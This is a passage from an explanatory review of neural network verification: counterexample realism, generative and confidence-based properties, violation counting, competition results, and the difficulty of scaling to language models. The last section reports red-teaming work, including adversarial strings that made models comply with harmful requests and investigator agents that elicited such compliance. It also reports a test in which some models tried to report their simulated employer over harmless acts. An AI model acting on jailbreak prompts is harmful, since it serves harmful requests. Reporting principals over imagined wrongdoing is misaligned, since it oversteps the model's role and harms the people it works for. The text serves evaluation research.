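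The alternative works with *activations*, the numbers that the network computes internally. Wu and Hilton's method splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and recombines the parts across recordings, so n recordings give n² combinations. It treats the parts as independent, which they may not be, and Parulekar and Liu find that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their own method approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

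Neither activation method has to find an input that causes the failure, so a developer can learn that the risk is too high without a counterexample, whether realistic or noise-like.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, hopes to go further by using a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* considers a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which can be estimated from about three million samples, whereas finding the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

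All these estimates still need an input distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts cause extreme resource use in 12 language models, and its results varied substantially with the prompt distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) avoids choosing a distribution by fixing the query. It samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer, but it does not show which queries the model will receive.

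Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses using the uniform distribution, which makes every possible input equally likely. This distribution includes every catastrophic input, but most of those may be unrealistic. The document suggests that making catastrophe less likely on random inputs might still make it less likely in practice. For the RSA-2048 trigger, the effect would be too small for sampling to detect, because each factor has about 309 digits and a random string of that length matches one with probability about 2 in 10³⁰⁹.

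The same document proposes that a weaker, trusted AI system judge whether each action is catastrophic, because nobody can define "catastrophic" as a formula. It notes that this judge may mistake some harmless actions for catastrophes, and that a worst-case search would then tend to return those mistakes. Image verification has a similar problem, because classifiers misread adversarial images.

### Choosing where to search

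If an engineer needs to know whether *any* input can cause a forbidden output, the verifier should search all inputs, and a noise-like counterexample is enough to show that one can. Showing that the network fails at its intended task requires a realistic counterexample, so the engineer should restrict the search to realistic inputs and check that people recognise the result. To find out whether the network becomes cautious as inputs become strange, the engineer should search the tail of the input distribution for high-confidence outputs. Estimating how often a failure will occur instead requires sampling or a rare-event estimate under a stated distribution.

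## Can counterexamples be kept meaningful without modelling the whole data distribution?

A model of every realistic input can be wrong, so some researchers model only how a known image may change, or only the few quantities that describe a scene. Others leave the inputs unrestricted and either change the property or measure how many inputs violate it.

### Learned changes to a real image

Local robustness covers only small changes to each pixel, whereas fog changes many pixels by a large amount, in a way that no simple formula describes. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, learn such changes from pairs of original and altered images. They train a conditional VAE, whose decoder G receives the original image x as well as a code. The verifier then searches the set

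S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ},

where two further networks compute the centre μ(x) and the spread σ(x) of the codes that suit x. The property requires the classifier to give every image in S(x) the correct label of x. Because x supplies the content of the picture, the decoder only has to learn one kind of change.

Wu and colleagues tried to prove the property for each of the first 100 test images that a classifier labelled correctly. The table gives the number of proofs they completed within 20 minutes per image.

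| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (MNIST) | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear (MNIST) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation (MNIST) | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Fog (CIFAR-10) | 84 | 64 | 11 |

For some of the remaining images, the search may have run out of time without finding a counterexample, so the fall from 76 to 4 does not mean that the classifier misreads 72 more sheared digits. The values of δ, which are measured in standard deviations of the code, are also small. Even a one-dimensional code lies within 0.1 standard deviations of its centre only about 8 per cent of the time.

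A counterexample is an altered version of one image. An engineer can compare the two to see what changed and check that the label still applies. If the alteration looks wrong, the problem is in the generator, which may need more training data for that kind of input. Wu and colleagues think people will have to check both the generated changes and the counterexamples.

The decoder slows these searches down, because the solver has to process it along with the classifier. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, remove it from the search. They cut the classifier after some of its layers and attach a reversible encoder there, which turns the features computed so far into a code. The solver starts from a set of codes, runs the encoder backwards to get features, and passes these through the rest of the classifier. The engineer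 can choose the set of codes in three ways:

- A *segment* joins the codes of two real images, such as two views of the same object.
- An *axis* varies one number of the code, which training has tied to an attribute such as glasses or rotation.
- A *region* is a box around the code of one image.

They checked 100 segments for a network that classifies faces as male or female. With a separate decoder in the search, the solver proved 61 segments using the smallest decoder and none using the largest. The new method proved between 88 and 99, depending on where they cut the classifier, and took at most a few seconds for each. They proved fewer than 10 per cent of regions, even when each number in the code could vary by only 0.01.

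The decoder turns a violating code into a picture, but it does not exactly reverse the encoder, so the classifier may still label the picture correctly. A decoded picture is a genuine counterexample only if the full classifier also gets it wrong. This was true of 34 per cent of the faces, 70 per cent of the clothing images and 85 per cent of the traffic signs. A short search near each failed code raised these shares to 100, 96 and 92 per cent. Nobody rated how realistic the pictures were.

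*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a real image, but lets the user choose the mistake that matters most. For example, confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h limit is more dangerous than confusing it with a no-passing sign. The tool ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the chosen confusion. It then uses a binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can change by ε without the score for "60 km/h" overtaking the score for "stop". For 784 pixels, this takes about ten calls to the verifier. The tool returns a group of pixels with a proof, but no counterexample.

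### Generators with named inputs

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, train a decoder whose inputs are physical quantities instead of the unlabelled codes of an ordinary VAE. The network they verify, P, estimates a car's distance from a lane marking using a camera image of 16 by 16 pixels. The decoder G takes the distance d and the angle θ between the car and the marking, and draws what the camera would see. They trained it on 10,000 images from a driving simulator, which also supplied the true distances and angles. The property is

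for all d and θ in a given range: |P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres.

Since d is an input to the decoder, every generated image comes with its correct answer, an advantage that Sinvad lacks.

Serrano and colleagues divided the range into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.6 degrees, and ran the solver on each cell separately. The solver proved the property in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. The analysis took 208 hours. The counterexamples lay in two areas: near the marking with the car turned one way, and almost three metres from it with the car turned the other way. An engineer can see this on a map of the cells without looking at any images, and a program can use the position and angle values directly.

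Some of these violations may result from errors in the decoder, since its images matched the originals with an average SSIM of only 0.82. The engineer can check a violation by setting the simulator to the same distance and angle and running the network on the simulated image.

A camera image depends on more than distance and angle. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added gaps to the lane marking and trained a conditional VAE to learn a code for them. They had to keep the encoder small, because otherwise the code for the gap also affected the rest of the scene. Even allowing errors of up to 0.5 metres, the solver verified only 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88. Wu and colleagues note that others have since used generative models to verify the safety of neural network controllers. The approach is harder to apply to handwriting, because nobody has a short list of quantities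 that determines what a seven looks like.

### Rejection classes and confidence thresholds

Strict global robustness fails wherever two classes meet. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a network with several classes could satisfy it only if the classes were separated by a strip of width ε in which either answer was acceptable. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) turns this strip into an extra class, ⊥, meaning that the network gives no answer.

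Let yⱼ be the highest score, and let Kᵢ be a limit on how much score i can change per unit of distance between two images. The score for the extra class is

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε).

If yⱼ is higher than this, no other class can overtake class j within distance ε, even if yⱼ falls and the other score rises as fast as possible. Otherwise, the network outputs ⊥. If the network outputs a class rather than ⊥ for each of two images at most 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. The highest-scoring class for that middle image must match both outputs, so the two outputs are the same. The network therefore satisfies this form of global robustness by construction, and there are no counterexamples for a verifier to find.

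Leino and colleagues use Euclidean distance. A distance of 1.58 corresponds to changing every MNIST pixel by about 6 per cent of the brightness range. At ε = 1.58, their network classified 97.0 per cent of the test images correctly, and 62.8 per cent were both correctly classified and certified. At ε = 0.3, these figures were 99.0 and 95.7 per cent.

The extra class does not reliably reject noise. Suppose ε is 1.58 and every Kᵢ is 1, so the winning score must lead by more than 3.16. The badly written 7 described earlier had scores of 12 for 7 and 11 for 1, so the network would output ⊥. Image B, the speckle, had scores of 12 for 7 and 2 for every other digit, so the network would classify it as a 7.

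Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the original classes and exclude low-confidence inputs from the property:

for all x and x′: if x and x′ are similar and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

Here conf(x) is the highest softmax probability. For robustness, two inputs are similar if every feature agrees to within a tolerance. For fairness, they must differ in a protected attribute and agree on the rest. The solver processes two copies of the network, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs.

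One of their networks classified credit applicants as good or bad risks. They found violations of robustness at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness for thresholds above 0.75. Another network, trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, could give different predictions for two people who differed only in ethnicity. The counterexample they examined had a confidence of 0.969. They proved that no such pair exists above 0.999, but whether one exists between these two values remains undecided.

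The undecided range comes from replacing softmax with straight-line pieces. With n classes, this can underestimate the confidence by as much as

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²,

plus a small term. The limit is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. To prove a property above a confidence of 0.99 for ten digits, the solver would have to use a threshold of 0.49, but the method's correctness proof requires confidence above 0.5. Athavale and colleagues accordingly restrict the method to networks with two to five classes.

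They also warn that a network whose confidence is low on every input satisfies the property trivially. The COMPAS network was right in 74 per cent of cases, so confidence above 0.999 would rarely be justified, and the proof may cover few real defendants.

The pairs are easy to read because each feature has a name, but they can be as unrealistic as the two four-year-old loan applicants if the network classifies them with high confidence. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adapts the definition to networks built from logic gates, so that a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver can check it.

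### Activation patterns

A property can also refer to the neurons inside a network. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, observe that images of the same class tend to activate many of the same neurons. To find the pattern for sevens, they run the training images of sevens through the network and count how often each neuron is active. They choose a threshold δ, such as 0.99, and sort the neurons:

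1. A neuron that is active for at least a share δ of the images must be on.
2. A neuron that is active for at most a share 1 − δ must be off.
3. Any other neuron may be on or off.

The verifier then checks whether the network predicts 7 for every input that follows the pattern. The totals below, across all ten digits, show how δ affects the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
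|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering δ by 0.01 loses about a fifth of the images, because each neuron can exclude a different 1 per cent of them. Geng and colleagues report that the patterns they could verify covered up to 84 per cent of the test images, while verified neighbourhoods of training images covered no test images. Two real images of the same digit usually differ by more than the changes that can fool the network, so a neighbourhood small enough to verify is too small to contain a new image.

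A pattern may still allow inputs unlike the data. In the toy network, suppose again that real inputs lie near the line x₁ = x₂, between 0 and 0.2. On these inputs, the first neuron is almost always on and the second is on about half the time, so the pattern requires only the first to be on. This excludes the half of the rectangle where x₁ is zero or negative, but the unrealistic counterexample (0.3, 0.7) follows the pattern.

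Similarly, speckle can follow the pattern for sevens if it activates the same neurons. To stay close to real images, Geng and colleagues also combine a pattern with the neighbourhood of one image. On CIFAR-10, this let them verify neighbourhoods up to ten times larger, but the proof does not cover altered images that break the pattern. An engineer can make up for this by rejecting any such image during use. The check takes little extra computation because the network computes the activations anyway.

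*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns that fix as few neurons as possible. A pattern that fixes fewer neurons covers more inputs, but it also gives the verifier more to prove.

### Measuring how often a property fails

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) calculates the *violation rate*, the share of inputs that violate the property among those that meet the precondition. It makes the inputs countable by rounding them to a fixed number of decimals.

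Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether any input in a region violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If both kinds exist, the method splits the region in two and repeats the checks on each part. Eventually, every region contains only violations or none, and the method adds up the violations. For a small network with two inputs, it counted 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7 per cent.

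The number of regions can grow very quickly, and the exact method did not finish within 24 hours on networks with five inputs. Marzari and colleagues therefore developed an approximate version:

1. Sample some violating inputs and split the region so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Keep one side at random, and repeat until the exact method can count the violations that remain.
3. After s splits, multiply this count by 2ˢ. Any given violation survives the splits with probability 1/2ˢ, so the result is correct on average.
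4. Reduce the estimate by about 1.4 per cent, repeat the whole procedure 350 times and keep the lowest estimate.

The lowest of the 350 estimates is too high only if all of them are, which has a probability below 1 per cent. Counting the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper limit in the same way. For one ACAS Xu network, a four-hour calculation put the violation rate of the "clear of conflict" property described earlier between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent.

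The violation rate treats all inputs as equally likely, so it can differ greatly from the failure rate in use. The toy network gives an example in each direction:

| Property | Real inputs | Violations in the rectangle | Violations among real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| y > −0.5 | 99% on the line from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.2), 1% at (0.3, 0.3) | 36% | 1% |
| y > −1.9 | All at (0.98, 0.98) | 0.2% | 100% |

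For an image classifier, the violation rate over all possible images would describe almost nothing but speckle.

To estimate the failure rate in use, an engineer can weight each region by the probability that a real input falls in it. Suppose that 97 per cent of the toy network's inputs lie in the square where both numbers are between 0 and 0.2, and 1 per cent lie in the square where both are between 0.5 and 1. Interval arithmetic shows that y is at least −0.4 throughout the first square and at most −0.5 throughout the second, so the property y > −0.5 always holds in the first and fails in the second. The remaining 2 per cent of inputs could satisfy or violate the property, so the probability of a violation is between 1 and 3 per cent. Splitting the rest of the rectangle would narrow this range.

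The engineer has to know the input distribution to do this. Flight records could supply it for a network whose five inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but for images the engineer would need a generative model again.

### Comparing the methods

For image classifiers, only learned changes and named scene parameters control what a counterexample looks like. Confidence thresholds and activation patterns determine which violations count, but an image that counts as a violation may still be noise.

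| | What the user supplies | What is guaranteed | What the user can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned changes | Pairs of original and altered images, and a limit δ | The right label for every change to one image that the generator can make within δ | An altered image to compare with the original |
| Named scene parameters | Images with known parameters, usually from a simulator | An error below the limit for every generated scene in a range | A distance and an angle, with a picture |
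| Rejection class | A distance ε, and a network trained with the extra class | The same class for any two accepted inputs within 2ε | Which inputs the network rejects |
| Confidence threshold | A threshold κ, and a definition of similar inputs | The same class for every input similar to a confident one | A pair of inputs, clear if the features have names |
| Activation pattern | Training images sorted by class, and a threshold δ | The expected class for every input that follows the pattern | An input that follows the pattern, possibly noise |
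| Violation rate or probability | Input ranges, and a distribution if the result is to be a probability | Limits on how often the property fails, with over 99% confidence in the approximate version | A percentage, and from the exact method a list of violating regions |

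## Does the approach work for large networks and for text?

The confined proofs described so far all concern small networks, and often shrunken images, partly because the verifier has to process the distribution model as well as the network. Toledo and colleagues left verifiers out of their drone experiment because the tools did not scale to that network, so it produced counterexamples but no proofs.

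### What a distribution model adds to the cost

In the longer version of their paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues measured how run time grows with the classifier's depth. They joined a small flow to classifiers with 1 to 15 layers and proved that each classifier labels every image the flow generates from a small region of codes as a 0. They used Marabou and ERAN, a tool based on abstract interpretation. Run time rose in proportion to depth. Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN, but both finished within seconds.

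Enlarging the region of codes had a much greater effect. Marabou reached the 200-second time limit on a region that ERAN handled in 20 milliseconds. But ERAN can't return counterexamples, so an engineer who wants to see a failure still needs Marabou or a falsifier.

In the conference version, Abu Zaid and colleagues timed checks of the global robustness property, which covers every image within ε of a generated one. They used full-size images of zeros and a two-layer classifier with 91 per cent accuracy. Marabou proved the property in 3.7 seconds. Proving robustness one image at a time took longer than the global proof after about 170 images with Marabou, or 160 with α,β-CROWN. When looking for violations, single-image searches took longer than the global search after about 23 images with Marabou and 7 with α,β-CROWN.

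These proofs used an ε of 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring levels in an ordinary 256-level image. With an ε of 0.1, the classifier was not robust.

The times also apply only to the small box of codes checked in place of the full level set. An engineer could not cover the rest with more boxes of the same size. Each code has 784 numbers, so filling a box twice as wide in every direction would take 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, of the original boxes. The solver would have to process the larger region in a single query, and the experiment with ERAN suggests that Marabou's run time could then rise steeply.

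A more accurate flow would increase the running time further. The flow in the timing experiment had one coupling block, while the flows Abu Zaid and colleagues trained to compare likelihoods had five, or ten for CIFAR-10.

### Verification tools in 2026

The file format is now less of an obstacle. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query refer to several networks and to neurons in hidden layers, so an engineer can write an activation pattern directly into the query. It also requires a number type, such as 32-bit floating point, for every input and output. Roy and colleagues added types because verifiers often treat a network's numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof about the exact network may not hold for the deployed one.

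Verifiers differ in how well they support the new queries. The 2026 verifier competition included 50 queries, called "isomorphic", about variants of the ACAS Xu networks. These queries came only in the new format. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, but only three other tools solved any.

The number of verification tools has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven, and Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 a year later. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in 2026. It solved 3,108 of the main track's 3,373 queries, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. If a team can build a whole verifier this way, adding support for a particular distribution model may now take much less work than it did when Xie and colleagues extended Marabou.

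The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on seven of the competition's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | What varies | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | Image generator and distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 inputs | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| LinearizeNN | Image generator and aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 inputs | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Dist Shift | Generator of sheared digits and classifier | 342,000 to 855,000 | The code for the change to one image | 64 | 8 | 0 |
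| cersyve | Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 inputs | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifier of photographs | 138 million | From one pixel value to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT | Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 pixel values | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 inputs | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The cGAN benchmark closely resembles confined verification. Its generator takes a distance and four random numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the view from a car with another vehicle that distance ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property requires the estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator.

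Each query covers only a small range of each of the five inputs. If each range covered a tenth of the input's possible values, covering every combination would take 100,000 queries. The 21 queries in the competition had an average time limit of about 17 minutes. If each of the 100,000 queries ran that long, they would take more than three years on one machine.

After a violation in this benchmark, an engineer has to look at the picture to tell which of the two networks is wrong, as with the digit detector described earlier. The second network also scores how real the picture looks, so a query could exclude pictures with low scores. The competition's queries limited only the estimated distance.

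### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, from the VGGNet16 benchmark. Some openly published language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

The properties that α,β-CROWN proved for VGG-16 are also local, since each concerns changes to the pixels of one photograph. By 2021, according to Albarghouthi, tools based on abstract interpretation could handle networks with up to a million neurons, but most work on verification dealt with small changes to an image like these. In the cersyve benchmark, by contrast, the properties must hold for every state of the control system within fixed bounds, but the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

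Language models are also harder to verify because they are *transformers*, which repeatedly multiply computed values together and apply softmax inside the network, while VGG-16 relies on ReLUs and other piecewise linear steps. The two vision transformers in the competition had only two and three layers, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose mistaken proofs.

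Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The weights of that layer take up about 4 gigabytes, but the computation needed about 27 gigabytes for a batch of 2,048 inputs, which is more than the 24 gigabytes on the graphics processors that most teams used in the competition.

Splitting the computation across two processors halved the memory each one needed but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. Neither method saves nearly enough memory for a language model.

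### Vectors that match no sentence

Verifiers usually work with numbers that can vary continuously, such as the pixel values of an image, but a sentence is a sequence of separate words. Researchers therefore represent a word or sentence as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and verify the network that processes the embedding.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes early tools of this kind. One of them, POPQORN, covers every vector within a certain distance of the original embedding. It proves robustness if the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for any other class. A later tool, DeepT, was designed for large transformers.

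Most of the vectors that such a proof covers do not represent any text. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, or word pieces, allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If an embedding has 30 numbers and each can take 10,000 values, there are 10¹²⁰ possible vectors, so at most one in 10²⁶ can come from a sequence of this length.

A proof is still useful, because it covers any real sentences whose embeddings lie in the region. A counterexample is less useful, since it may be a vector that no sentence produces. An engineer can at least look at a noise-like image, but can't read a list of 30 numbers as text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between such regions and the meanings they should represent the *embedding gap*.

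The safeNLP benchmark tries to narrow this gap by building each region from real variations of a sentence. Its sentences come from two collections, one about users asking whether a chatbot is human and one about medical queries. The designers preprocessed each collection into a positive and a negative class. They constructed each property as follows:

1. Take a sentence from the positive class, for example one that asks whether the chatbot is a robot.
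2. Make variations that keep its meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model reword the sentence.
3. Convert the variations into vectors with the embedding model Sentence-BERT.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
5. Require the classifier to assign every vector in the box to the positive class.

The box fits the variations only loosely. In two dimensions, the smallest box around (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1), which may be far from any paraphrase. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and the variations of one sentence can be near only a few of them. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the positive class would be wrong.

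The classifiers violated 662 of the 1,080 properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a gradient attack first, found all 662, so these violations were easy to find. The competition checks only that the classifier gives the wrong answer for the vector, so this total does not measure how many real paraphrases the classifiers misclassify.

An engineer could estimate that number by embedding new paraphrases and running the classifier on them. If it classifies them all correctly and none lies near the counterexample, the box is probably too large. A smaller box would be easier to verify but would leave out more of the paraphrases users might write.

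The verifier processes only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, so the proof covers a new sentence only if Sentence-BERT maps it into the box. The benchmark's designers suggest that a verified classifier of this kind could screen inputs before they reach a larger model.

Listing the permitted changes gives more control over the text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let each word change to any word on a list of similar ones. If a sentence has 12 words with five alternatives each, there are 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, versions. Testing them all would be slow, but a tool can take each number in a word's embedding, compute an interval that contains its values for all six options, and then pass these intervals through the network.

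Intervals still include vectors between the listed words. An engineer can get a readable counterexample by searching the list itself, which always returns actual words. The result may still be awkward, because substitutes that each fit the sentence may not fit together. A list of substitutes also leaves out paraphrases that change the word order.

### Unreadable and fluent prompts

For large language models, evaluators search for failures without trying to prove that none exist. A search over all possible token sequences can return text as hard to interpret as a noise image. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found strings of word fragments and punctuation that caused models to comply with harmful requests. Some strings also worked on models that the search had not used. The strings revealed a real weakness, but an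 evaluator cannot tell from reading one why it works or which ordinary prompts might have the same effect.

A language model can serve as a distribution model for text, because it gives a probability for each token based on the ones before it. For a prompt of n tokens, its *perplexity* is

exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 typically have a perplexity in the thousands or higher. A search can favour prompts with low perplexity, much as VeriFlow restricts a search to images with high density.

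In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are very small by today's standards. They searched for a prompt and an output together, such as a harmless prompt about a public figure that leads to an insulting completion. Their search could also favour prompts to which a language model assigns high probability. Even so, one published prompt about Barack Obama consisted of ordinary words that did not form a sensible phrase.

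A prompt with low perplexity is not necessarily realistic. A prompt that repeats a phrase many times has low perplexity because a language model can predict each repetition, but few users would write it. The same problem occurred with image models that gave high likelihoods to plain pictures.

The later paper *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains language models, called *investigators*, to write the prompts. An investigator receives a description or example of a behaviour and writes prompts to produce it. The investigators succeeded on every request in a subset of a standard collection of harmful requests, and caused false statements in 85 per cent of cases in a separate test. People could understand the prompts, so an evaluator can describe the strategy behind a prompt, write variations and check which still work.

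An evaluator also has to check that the output is really a failure. If a prompt asks a model to repeat a false statement and the model does so, it has only followed the instruction. The altered house numbers from Sinvad raised a similar problem.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) extends this approach to whole conversations. One model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, including any tools, and another scores the transcript. In a trial with 14 models, some tried to report their simulated employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. By varying how serious the offence was, Anthropic found that the models were partly reacting to the form of the story. This test needed readable scenarios, since an unreadable string has no comparable detail to vary.

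Fluent prompts may not be typical of what users write. An investigator that succeeds on every request shows that readable prompts can cause the behaviour, but its success rate does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter it.
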